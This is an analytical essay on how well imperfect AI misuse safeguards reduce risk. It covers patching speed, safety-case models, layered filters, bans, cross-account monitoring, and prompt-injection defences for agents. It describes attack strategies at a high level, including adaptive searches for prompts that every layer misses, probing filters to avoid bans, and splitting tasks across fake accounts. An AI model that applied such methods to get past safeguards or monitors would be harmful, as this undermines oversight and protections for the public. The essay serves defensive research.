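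For this calculation, uplift must be the chance of success with AI minus the chance without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead divides the first chance by the second. That ratio is 11 for each novice in the example and only 1.1 for each expert, although the model adds four times as much to each expert's chance of success. The ratio is still useful for describing how much an attacker improves. By the paper's estimates, the best AI of the time improved the attacker's chances in all but two of the modelled scenarios.

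### When attacks spread

The 20-hour figure holds only if everyone has to break the filter alone. Once someone publishes a technique, even the 900 least patient people can copy it, and the filter stops nobody until the developer patches it.

Suppose usable attacks become public at an average rate r, and each stays open for a time d, the exposure window. On average, rd attacks are open at any moment. If they appear at random and independently of one another, the chance that none is open is e^(−rd). At least one is therefore open for a fraction

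1 − e^(−rd)

of the time. The table applies this to 12 attacks a year. For the last two columns, it assumes that the filter protects as well as in the earlier example when no attack is open and not at all when one is.

| Time to patch | Share of the year with an open attack | Risk removed if all are equally dangerous | Risk removed if the ten most persistent carry 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 96% | 4.8% |
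| 3 days | 9% | 90% | 4.5% |
| 30 days | 63% | 37% | 1.9% |

When all attackers are equally dangerous, patching in three days instead of 30 more than doubles the filter's benefit, even if each new attack is as easy to find as the last. Halving the number of public attacks would help as much as halving the time to patch, because they affect the benefit only through their product, rd.

The formula still applies when some attacks stay open longer than others, because d can be an average. But a few slow patches can raise that average a lot. If a developer patches eleven out of every twelve attacks in three days and takes a year over the twelfth, the average is 33 days, and an attack is open about 66% of the time. Sangfor's 16-hour patching cycle would also underestimate d if attackers had been using a jailbreak for a month before the cycle began.

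Attacks may not be independent either. One newly discovered weakness can produce several jailbreaks at once, so their exposure windows overlap. If the 12 attacks came in four batches of three, 30-day patches would leave the filter open about 28% of the time instead of 63%. The formula also assumes that each patch closes the attack completely, that everyone hears about a public attack at once, and that people try to misuse the model at random times.

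The assumption about timing matters most for people who can wait. With 12 public attacks a year, someone who finds that no current attack works has to wait about a month on average for the next one, however quickly the developer patches. Checking a forum once a day takes little effort, so a patient person whose misuse takes an afternoon can wait for an attack that works. Fast patching should protect best against long projects. If the misuse takes six months of regular help, an attack that works for three days covers only a small part of the project, and the person needs one working attack after another.

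### From red-team hours to a decision

To use a model like this, a developer needs estimates for its terms. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a post from February 2025, recommends five steps for gathering and judging evidence. First, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve and which attackers they must withstand. Second, it describes the safeguards it plans to use, including those that limit access and those that keep the others effective over time. Third, it collects evidence, such as red-teaming results and tests on fixed datasets, with help from outsiders. Fourth, it plans regular reassessments, because people will find new jailbreaks. Fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and ideally lets outsiders criticise its reasoning.

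Under these steps, the developer chooses the pass mark. In the post's example, a company turns a ban on malicious cyberattacks into a requirement that its safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. Taken literally, that requires worst-case robustness. In May 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addressed which measurements and thresholds should decide whether a company releases a model, and presented the work of Clymer and colleagues as one possible answer.

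Clymer and colleagues propose a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a British defence standard's definition of the term: a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. In the simplest version for AI, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help with the harm in question. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper can't argue this, because its assistant would give meaningful help without safeguards. The developer instead argues that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a ceiling, which a filter can do even if people sometimes get past it.

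To measure how much the safeguards slow people down, the developer gives red-team testers a representative set of harmful requests. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful it is compared with the unprotected assistant's answer. The developer then plots the number of requests each tester has got answers to against the time spent evading the safeguards. This is more informative than the time to the first jailbreak, because some jailbreaks work only once and others work on every request.

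The test deliberately favours the attacker. Testers can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. Testers also learn each answer's score and can keep trying until the score is high enough. The developer pays them for getting past the safeguards, drops contractors who do much worse than the rest, and makes sure nobody on the team owns shares in the company.

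Clymer and colleagues then calculate the annual risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of serious attempts a year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after someone has put in time t, and f(t) describes how long people keep trying. The integral averages the chance of success over people with different amounts of patience. The developer calculates R with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. Only p(t) changes between the three.

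For the protected assistant, they get p(t) by delaying the unprotected assistant's curve:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is how many the attacker makes per day, and E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for all of them. Suppose 100 answers at five a day would give someone a 10% chance of success after 20 days. If evading the safeguards for those 100 requests takes another 30 days, that person reaches 10% after 50 days. Anyone who would have given up between day 20 and day 50 no longer reaches 10%. And if the person could have reached 10% in 45 days without any assistant, the protected assistant doesn't get them there sooner.

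### Which inputs are guesses

Only one of the seven inputs to this calculation comes mainly from red-teaming.

| Input | Where the hypothetical developer gets it |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts a year | Survey of experts |
| Damage per success | Survey of experts |
| How long people keep trying | Survey of experts |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Survey of experts |
| Chance of success with the unprotected assistant | Experts' estimates from tests of the model's capabilities |
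| Requests made per day | Experts' estimates from tests of the model's capabilities |
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-teaming, with adjustments and extrapolation |

If the experts overestimate the number of attempts or the damage tenfold, every risk figure is ten times too high, but the share of risk that the filter removes stays the same. A developer can therefore compare two versions of a filter without knowing either number, though it needs both to decide whether the remaining risk is below the ceiling.

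The guess about persistence is harder to avoid, and more red-teaming doesn't make it less uncertain. In the example of the 1,000 people, the filter removed either 99% or 5% of the risk, depending entirely on how much harm the ten most persistent people would do. People who would try to build a weapon are rare and secretive, so researchers can't survey a representative sample of them about how long they would keep trying.

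Clymer and colleagues also make six simplifying assumptions. They assume that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, that attempts are spread evenly over the year, and that each attempt is independent of the others. They also assume that an attacker makes the same requests in the same order with or without the safeguards, and doesn't benefit from more than a fixed number of requests a day. The last assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, which ignores the jailbreak tax and so probably overstates the risk. They admit that some assumptions are false but say that a developer can choose the numbers so that the errors overestimate risk.

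One simulation estimates how quickly a developer would have to react if its safeguards suddenly failed. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak becomes public, and the protected assistant begins to behave like the unprotected one. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to rise above the maximum acceptable level. The developer has promised to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which leaves two months to spare.

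This looks much less alarming than the exposure-window formula, in which protection ends as soon as an attack becomes public. The difference is that misuse in the simulation takes a novice months of work, and a jailbreak speeds up only the remaining work. Clymer and colleagues say a one-month response would be too slow for a harm that takes a few days. They call the one-month figure arbitrary, and the three months depend on invented settings. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers.

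The hypothetical developer retrains the assistant and its filters every 24 hours on whatever jailbreaks it has found or bought, instead of waiting a month to patch individual ones. It buys jailbreaks on black markets once a novice could afford them. This patching is awkward to test because a tester with a universal jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered in one sitting, while a novice might have use for only three answers a day. In the test, the developer therefore patches after every three successful answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

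The method suits slow projects that need many answers. It is much harder to apply when a few requests are enough to do serious harm, or when there are so many routes to harm that no set of requests can represent them all. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is generally better than no model. Choosing every number pessimistically would be safer, but they warn that this could raise false alarms and burden companies for no reason. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) says that developers and outside researchers have only begun to explore ways of turning safeguard tests into estimates of the remaining risk.

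### What spam filters achieved

Email providers have run leaky filters for decades. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), tested two common types on messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both types add up a weight for each word and block the message if the total is too high. A spammer can lower the total by adding words that are common in ordinary email.

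Adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through when the spammer had no feedback from the filter. With feedback, the spammer needed far fewer words but had to send test messages to find them.

| Filter | Extra words with no test messages | Extra words after a short search | Extra words after a long search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 112 | 59 (about 3,100 test messages) | 29 (about 62,000) |
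| Maximum entropy | 149 | 20 (about 4,300 test messages) | 9 (about 69,000) |

Before the attacks, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter, but it was easier to beat once the spammer could test it. A companion paper, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning*, studies how an attacker who doesn't know a filter's internal settings, as spammers usually don't, can learn enough about the filter to get past it.

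A long search for a way past a filter is worthwhile only if the spammer can then deliver enough messages. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million past a filter. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 test messages may be too many. The equivalent for a jailbreak is the number of harmful requests it gets the model to answer, including requests from everyone who copies it.

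Lowd and Meek ask whether spam filtering is still worthwhile if adding a few dozen words to a message can defeat it, and they answer that filters should be retrained often. Attacks that added up to 100 words per message cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 99.9%. After retraining on examples of the altered spam, both filters blocked about as much as before the attacks. But the test after retraining used the same lists of words, so it doesn't show how long the recovery would last against a spammer who looked for new ones. Lowd and Meek expect the outcome to depend on which side responds faster, and they "assume (and hope!)" that it is the filter's side.

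Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured what spammers gained from their messages. They infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that criminals used to send spam, and changed the links in some of its messages so that people who clicked on an advertisement for an online pharmacy reached a harmless copy of the site. Over 26 days, Storm's computers tried to send 347,590,389 of these advertisements. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to make purchases, which would have totaled $2,731.88.

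That is less than $8 in sales per million messages, and Kanich and colleagues think the spammers probably sold on commission and kept about half. At the time, paying someone else to send a million messages cost nearly $80, so sending this campaign that way would have cost more than $25,000, about nine times its total sales. Storm's owners still kept sending it. Kanich and colleagues infer that the owners were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves and sending the messages far more cheaply.

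With margins this thin, even a weak filter could make spamming unprofitable. Suppose it cost Storm's owners $3 to send a million messages that earned them about $3.90. If a new filter stopped a quarter of the messages that used to get through, they would earn about $2.93 per million and lose money on every batch. That would give them a reason to end the whole campaign, including the messages the filter would have missed. Kanich and colleagues, whose figures are much less certain, similarly suggest that such spammers may be "economically susceptible to new defenses".

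Spammers who can still profit after a new filter is introduced can respond by sending more. According to Kanich and colleagues, better filters and blocklists led spammers to vary every message and build large networks of infected computers. They cite an estimate of more than 120 billion spam messages a day, and say that the long contest between spammers and defenders had not significantly changed the spam problem. But only about one pharmacy spam message in 15,000 reached the inbox of their Gmail test accounts, and none reached the inbox at Hotmail, so the filters still prevented most of the nuisance for users of those services.

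Blocklisting was often fast as well. Many of Storm's computers were already on a widely used blocklist when they received their orders to send spam. For those that the blocklist's operators added later, the median delay was an hour and a half. Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their sales figures to other campaigns, because they studied only one network for a few weeks.

### Do the same reasons apply to rare, severe harms?

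The comparison with spam works best for high-volume misuse, such as automated scams. A scammer makes little profit from each attempt and needs many victims, so if getting past a filter adds a few cents to every message, some scams stop being worth running. A developer can also see enough cases to tell whether a patch has reduced them.

Someone who wants to kill many people may keep going until he runs out of time, money or determination. He has no profit margin to protect, so a small increase in cost might not affect him at all. He also needs far fewer successes than a spammer does. A spam filter that misses one message in 15,000 is excellent because each missed message wastes only a few seconds of its reader's time. But if a filter for weapons requests misses one project in 15,000, that project could do more harm than the filter prevented.

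Expected harm still takes this into account, because D is larger when a success does more damage. But nobody can check the estimate against experience. Suppose a filter cuts the rate of a catastrophe from one in 20 years to one in 100, preventing 80% of the expected harm. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 78% without the filter and 95% with it, so five quiet years would tell the developer very little about whether the filter had helped.

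Email providers also get steady corrections from their users. Lowd and Meek could train their filters on half a million messages because Hotmail's users had recognised spam and labelled it. Someone who gets weapons instructions from a jailbroken model won't report the filter's mistake, and the harm, if any, may come months later. Without that feedback, a developer may be slow to learn that an attack is in use, which lengthens the exposure window.

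The filter has one advantage against severe harms, because a project that takes months gives the developer time to find and patch a jailbreak before the attacker finishes, whereas spam does its small harm within minutes of arriving. A leaky filter should reduce risk most when the people who would gain most from the model are novices who need long, repeated help, and least when a skilled and determined person needs only one or two facts.

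Even a large reduction may leave too much risk. If the catastrophe in the example would kill a million people, the filter cuts expected deaths from 50,000 a year to 10,000. A developer that has already released the model should clearly keep the filter on, but one still deciding whether to release it has to justify the remaining 10,000 expected deaths a year.

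## Do several leaky layers add up to a strong one?

A developer whose filter leaves too much risk can put a second filter behind it. The usual argument for doing so is that if each filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the misses are independent, the pair misses 10% of 10%, or 1%. A third such filter would cut that to 0.1%.

In practice the misses are rarely independent. If two filters each miss a share p of harmful requests, and c is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

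p² + c·p(1 − p)

If each filter misses 10% of harmful requests (p = 10%), the pair misses 1% when the correlation c is 0 and 10% when c is 1, where both filters miss exactly the same requests. At c = 0.5, the pair misses 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The second filter then catches 45% of what the first one missed, down from 90% at c = 0.

### Why filters miss the same requests

Two filters trained on the same public jailbreaks will both be weak against whatever those jailbreaks leave out. Filters built on similar language models will also share weaknesses. The one threat that Sangfor's patching system couldn't fix used a language its models handled poorly, and a second filter based on similar models would probably have missed it too. Some harmful requests look so ordinary that almost any filter would let them through.

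An adaptive attacker makes the problem worse by looking for cases that every layer misses. Suppose he tries different wordings at random. Against one filter with a 10% miss rate, he needs about 10 tries on average. Against two such filters, he needs about 100 if their misses are independent, but only about 18 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The second filter makes the search longer, and how much risk that removes depends on how long attackers keep trying.

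In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked three image-classifier defences that each combined several weaker ones. One compared the classifier's answers on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. Its designers had reported that it detected static attacks with 99.74% accuracy. Reducing the colours forced an attacker to alter images of handwritten digits more, about 2.8 times as much in the strictest version, but smoothing added nothing, and the combination was not much stronger than colour reduction alone. He, Wei and colleagues also combined three detectors from separate research groups. Fooling all three took hardly more alteration than fooling the strongest one, partly because images made to fool one defence often fooled others.

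### Seven layers around one model

Security guides often recommend stacking safeguards on the grounds that their mistakes are probably uncorrelated. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) say in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that nobody had measured whether this was true for any pair of safeguards around a language model. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model fairly easy to jailbreak, and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. Two of the safeguards look for odd text in the prompt, two are probes that read the model's internal activity, one is an added instruction that encourages refusal, and one takes a vote over scrambled copies of the prompt. The last is a guard model, a separate network trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers.

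The main attack was a search program that the researchers adapted to each safeguard. For safeguards that only screen prompts, the program could return only prompts that passed the screen. If a safeguard changes how the model answers, the program evaluated each prompt by its effect on the protected model. Running the guard model on every prompt would have taken too much compute, so the program checked the most promising ones in rounds. Each search started from prompts that had already worked on the unprotected model.

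One way to look for shared weaknesses is to attack each safeguard separately and compare which requests got answered. For the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, the correlations were between 0.49 and 0.65. However, some requests are easier to get answered than others even without safeguards. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the attack on the model with no safeguards, the results of different runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Allowing for these differences between requests removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards. The safeguards weren't independent, but Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't attribute the overlap to how the safeguards work.

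In a real system, a single prompt has to get past every layer, so the researchers also ran the same 800 attack prompts through each safeguard. Two of the safeguards had a correlation of 1 with each other, but only because neither blocked any prompts. Two others blocked 7 and 30, and the guard model blocked 786.

Finally, they attacked the assembled system. The last column below shows how many of 100 harmless prompts, written as counterparts to the harmful ones, went unanswered.

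| Safeguards in place | Harmful requests answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Vote over scrambled copies | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 26% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 83% |

Adding six weaker layers to the guard model reduced successful attacks from nine in 300 to seven, a difference that could easily be chance. It also more than tripled refusals of harmless prompts. The six layers together did somewhat better than the best of them did alone. None of the four pairs of safeguards the researchers tested did better than its stronger member.

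Testing the layers separately made the full system look more secure than it was. The usual argument multiplies the success rates of attacks on each layer, which for the six weaker layers predicts that about 14% of attacks get through. The actual figure was 57%. The prediction is too low partly because each rate counts requests that the model itself wouldn't answer as failed attacks, so multiplying the rates counts those failures six times. Counting only the requests that got past all six layers in separate attacks gives a better estimate, 47%, but that is still too low. Combining the layers also made the system refuse 23 harmless prompts that no single layer had refused.

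The guard model did much worse against a second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts. This attack made about a thirtieth as many tries as the first and got answers to 22% of requests with no safeguards and 19% with the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the attempts against the guard model failed, but 78% failed without safeguards. The instruction that encourages refusal, which had been useless against the first attack, cut the second attack's success rate to 7%.

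That contrast is the study's best argument for layers. A developer who doesn't know which attack is coming may want both safeguards, even if neither makes the other harder to beat. The rest of the evidence is less favourable, but it comes from two small, old models and mostly weak layers. On the second model, Llama 2, none of 300 attempts got past all seven layers, but the system also refused every harmless prompt. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that FAR.AI's search failed to break, both use several layers, and their developers put far more work into each layer than went into those in the study.

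### Combinations against published attacks

Layers look much more effective when the attacks don't adapt. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) started with 19 published attacks and 15 defences. They selected five attacks to represent the different types, then tested combinations of input filters, prompt changes, and output filters.

Their most protective combination has two input filters, a safety instruction and three output filters. On two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, it cut the success of the five attacks by an average of 97.4%. It also reduced usefulness by 9.2% on three other models, measured by how often a judge preferred the protected model's answers to those of a reference model. Answers took about two seconds longer. Without the safety instruction and one output filter, the combination still cut attack success by 94.6%, while the loss of usefulness fell to 7.8%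 and the extra delay to half a second.

The results allow a rough check of the independence argument. Attacks succeeded 46% as often with the input filter PromptGuard as with no filter, and 20% as often with another input filter, WildGuard. If the two filters' misses were independent, using both would have reduced this to about 9%. The actual figure was 13%, which implies a correlation of about 0.2 between their misses. This estimate is crude because the figures are averages over five attacks and two models, but it suggests that a second filter can add a good deal of protection against attackers who don't adapt.

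The combination also cut attack success on two newer small models, by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with almost no loss of usefulness on ordinary requests. However, it blocked about 8% of harmless prompts chosen to test for excessive caution, while the unprotected models blocked none.

None of the five attacks was adapted to these defences, including the one called "Adaptive". Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success against undefended models, and acknowledge that they may have missed attacks aimed at particular defences. The 97.4% is therefore a guide only to how well the layers would work against someone who copies a published jailbreak.

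### Building the layers with an attacker in mind

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that a layered system which stopped conventional attacks could still fail often against an attack designed for layered systems. They recommend that developers hide which layer blocked a request by giving every refusal the same format and response time. A combination lock shows why. If a lock has two ten-digit dials and both must be right at once, someone guessing may have to try all 100 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, they need at most 20 tries.

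This advice can conflict with being open with users. Someone whose harmless question gets blocked would like to know why, and when Anthropic passes a blocked question to a weaker model, the user learns that something triggered the filter. To find weaknesses sooner, developers can still give the information to their own testers, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

McKenzie and colleagues also advise developers not to use publicly available models, or models too closely related to them, as filters. Otherwise an attacker could practise on a copy, as Carlini and Wagner's third attacker did with image detectors. Finally, McKenzie and colleagues recommend testing the whole system against attacks designed to get past several layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results support this, since their separate tests of each layer underestimated both successful attacks and refusals of harmless prompts.

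### Bans make failure costly

However many filters a developer adds, an attacker can keep trying if a failed attempt costs nothing. Monitoring users over time changes this, because each attempt then carries some risk of losing the account. If that risk is 1% per attempt and an attacker needs 200 attempts, the chance of finishing undetected is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

Bans also make patches more valuable. Without bans, a patch that raises the number of attempts needed from 200 to 400 would only double the attacker's work. With the same 1% risk of detection per attempt, it also cuts the chance of finishing undetected to under 2%. Bans help much less when a filter breaks quickly. An attacker who needs only 46 attempts, the typical number for the automated search against PIGuard, would finish undetected about 63% of the time.

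Monitoring can also use evidence too weak to justify a ban on its own. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of harmless requests and half of an attacker's attempts. If one flag led to a ban, someone who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have a 39% chance of losing the account. If a ban required three flags, that chance would fall to about 1.4%, while an attacker would still have a 94% chance of being caught within ten attempts. Real flags are less evenly spread. A security researcher might get three in a morning, so a developer needs a way to tell such people from attackers.

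The simplest way for an attacker to get around a ban is to open a new account. At a 1% risk of a ban per attempt, an attacker would lose about two accounts over 200 attempts, which matters little if accounts are cheap and anonymous. Attackers can also send harmless-looking probes that reveal how the filter behaves without arousing much suspicion. If these reduced the risk to 0.1% per attempt, the chance of completing 200 attempts without a ban would rise from 13% to 82%. An attacker can also spread the attempts over months or over many accounts, so that no single account looks suspicious.

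The best-documented example of large-scale account switching involves copying a model, not jailbreaking it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place". One service that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other traffic.

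Even so, the monitoring partly worked. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that the company caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. But that campaign was huge, and someone who needed 200 answers from a few accounts would leave much less evidence.

Published ban counts are weak evidence of how often bans stop misuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, but doesn't explain the nearly eightfold rise from the 1.45 million Anthropic had reported for the previous six months. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country as grounds for a ban, along with repeated violations of the usage policy, so the totals don't show how many banned users were trying to get past a filter. They also don't give the risk of a ban per attempt,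 which the calculation above needs.

The company received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every nine or ten appeals. This rate doesn't measure the share of all bans that were mistaken, because some people with a good case never appeal, and people who run thousands of fake accounts have little reason to appeal.

### Looking for patterns across accounts

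A developer can make new accounts less useful to attackers by looking for related requests across accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this as requests arrive. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. If a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model reviews the examples together to determine whether they belong to one harmful project. The system noticeably slows only about 1% of traffic.

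To test it, the researchers used cybersecurity exercises and created attacks that split each task across accounts. With a threshold strict enough to keep false positives modest, an ordinary monitor caught only about 20% of these attacks, although it caught nearly all attacks that split a task within a single conversation.

The new monitor did better, but the improvement depended on how much harmless traffic surrounded the attacks. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught between 81% and 87% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and a false-positive rate of 1.5%, the new monitor caught 66% of attacks and the ordinary one caught 55%. A real service would have far more harmless traffic than that. A false-positive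 rate of 1.5% is also about 30 times the refusal rate Cunningham and colleagues reported for their filter.

Six red-teamers with full knowledge of how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking successive versions of it under 1,159 user names. They found ways to keep related requests out of the same group. They also found that ambiguous examples stayed in the system's memory too long and caused false positives. Brown and colleagues changed the design to address both problems.

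In the same exercise, the researchers unexpectedly found that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts built up across sessions. This held even when the attacker switched user names, because people tend to reuse variants of the same attack. The finding partly addresses the problem of attackers who open new accounts within minutes, since they also have to change their technique.

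Splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces remains harder to catch. Some of the same researchers had tested this in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), where attackers could also use weaker models for part of the work. Splitting tasks gave attackers more help than the best existing jailbreaks, and often got past a monitor that tracked requests across conversations. Brown and colleagues also concede that someone who works very hard to disguise the pieces can still complete part of a project.

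Because this kind of evidence is uncertain, a developer may prefer a milder response than a ban. Luo and Han note that companies may apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations. Someone flagged by mistake would then have more harmless requests blocked but could keep using the service. An attacker would have to get past the stricter filter and might not know that it had changed.

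## When is a leaky filter useless, or worse than none?

A developer that runs a filter on its own servers can patch it, watch who attacks it and ban them. With some protections, the defender can't do any of these things. Others are used against attackers who need only one success or can easily switch to a different model. A filter can also cause harm itself.

### When nobody can patch in time

Fawkes is a free program that slightly alters people's photos before they post them online. It aims to spoil face-recognition systems that companies train on photos collected from the web. A system trained on the altered photos learns to associate the person with features that their real face doesn't have, so it should fail to recognise them in an ordinary picture from a security camera. By April 2021, people had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times.

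Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photos of 530 celebrities. Both worked against a standard system, which misidentified protected people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. But anyone can use the two tools, so a company that wants to recognise everyone can run them on photos it already has and train its system to match the altered versions with the originals. When the researchers trained a system this way, it recognised protected people as reliably as anyone else.

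The company could also wait for better technology. The original version of Fawkes fooled only the system it was designed against. An update in April 2021 raised the error rate of a newer system to 100%, but it failed against MagFace, a system released the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace, but not a system that the researchers built on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI.

The update couldn't change photos that companies had already collected. When half of a person's photos carried the old alterations and half the new ones, the system that the update targeted misidentified that person only 6% of the time. An old photo leaves someone exposed for as long as it is useful, which is a long time because faces change slowly. A system trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise the same person at 30. Even a perfect tool would come too late for most people, because a company could choose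 to train only on photos from before the first such tool existed.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that companies can adapt without reducing accuracy. A company can keep its most accurate system and use the more robust one only when the first has low confidence, which happened for fewer than 2% of ordinary images. This weakens the argument that delay is still useful because companies won't bother to adapt for a few protected users.

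Artists use similar tools to stop image generators from copying their style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested three of them, Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. For each artist, they trained one generator on 18 protected pictures and another on unprotected pictures, then asked people to compare the two generators' images. People would prefer the first generator's images about half the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly. The most effective attack added random noise to the protected pictures and enlarged them with standard software. After this step, people preferred the first generator's images more than 40% of the time for the median artist, whichever of the three tools was used.

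Glaze had some effect on a forger who did not try to remove it, since people then preferred the first generator's images 30% of the time. Glaze's developers also released version 2.1 to counter the attacks in the study. An artist who keeps producing new work can benefit more from such an update than someone trying to hide their face. But forgers can still use the artist's older pictures, which Hönig and colleagues expect to help them considerably.

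Tools for removing the protection have improved too. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a program from the same year that learns to recognise the patterns added by tools like Glaze and subtracts them from the picture. To train it, an attacker needs pairs of protected and unprotected images, which anyone with a copy of the protection tool can make. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) uses FLUX, a ready-made image model, so a forger may not have to train a removal tool.

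A filter published alongside an open-weight model is even easier to defeat, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out and the developer can't put it back. So it stops only people who don't know it is optional. Such filters are still useful to a business that builds a chatbot on the model, because its customers send requests to the business's servers and can't remove the filter. They are also useful against prompt injection, because the person who could switch the filter off is the one it protects.

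### When one success is enough

An agent with access to someone's email and bank account can do serious damage after a single successful prompt injection. Simon Willison, a software developer who often writes about prompt injection, says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". He has said the same of 99%.

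Even if a filter blocks 99% of injections, an attacker who can keep trying will probably get one through. An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can send one message to each of a million agents and hijack 10,000 of them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), calls this kind of attack the most concerning, because the attacker can build it cheaply and use it on many people at once.

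Some agents seem to do much better than 99%. Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant and make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, this would put the success rate below about one in 2,000 with 95% confidence. But the assistant's instructions explicitly forbade what the attackers wanted it to do, so the result may not apply to attacks with goals the instructions don't forbid. Even at a success rate of one in 2,000, a million messages would hijack 500 agents.

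Another response is to limit what a hijacked agent can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends building agents so that, once they have read untrusted text, nothing in that text can trigger a harmful action, whether or not the agent recognises the attack.

The best-known attempt at this is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that the design uses two language models and labels data from untrusted sources. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web article and send the summary to Alice. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to fetch the article, summarise it and send the summary to Alice. The other model, which can't take any actions, reads the article and writes the summary. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where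 each piece of data came from.

An instruction hidden in the article could not make the agent forward the user's email, because the program has no step for that, but it could still corrupt the summary. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to an address given in the article, the attacker might control that address, so CaMeL also applies security policies that can block the message.

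This protection makes agents much less useful. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a program that rewrites its injections based on which earlier ones worked. The table shows some results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older small model.

| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed | Adaptive attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67% | 52% |
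| PIGuard | Filters text | 44% | 28% |
| Protect AI | Filters text | 47% | 15% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions | 49% | 6% |
| Progent | Limits actions | 63% | 8% |
| ROPE | Limits actions | 60% | 4% |
| CaMeL | Limits actions | 26% | Under 1% |

CaMeL was the safest and completed the fewest tasks. On newer models, it cut the share of tasks completed from 70% to 40% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and from 63% to 28% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). The two filters in the table also reduced task completion, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. They let through far more attacks than CaMeL did, although PIGuard had stopped every static attack.

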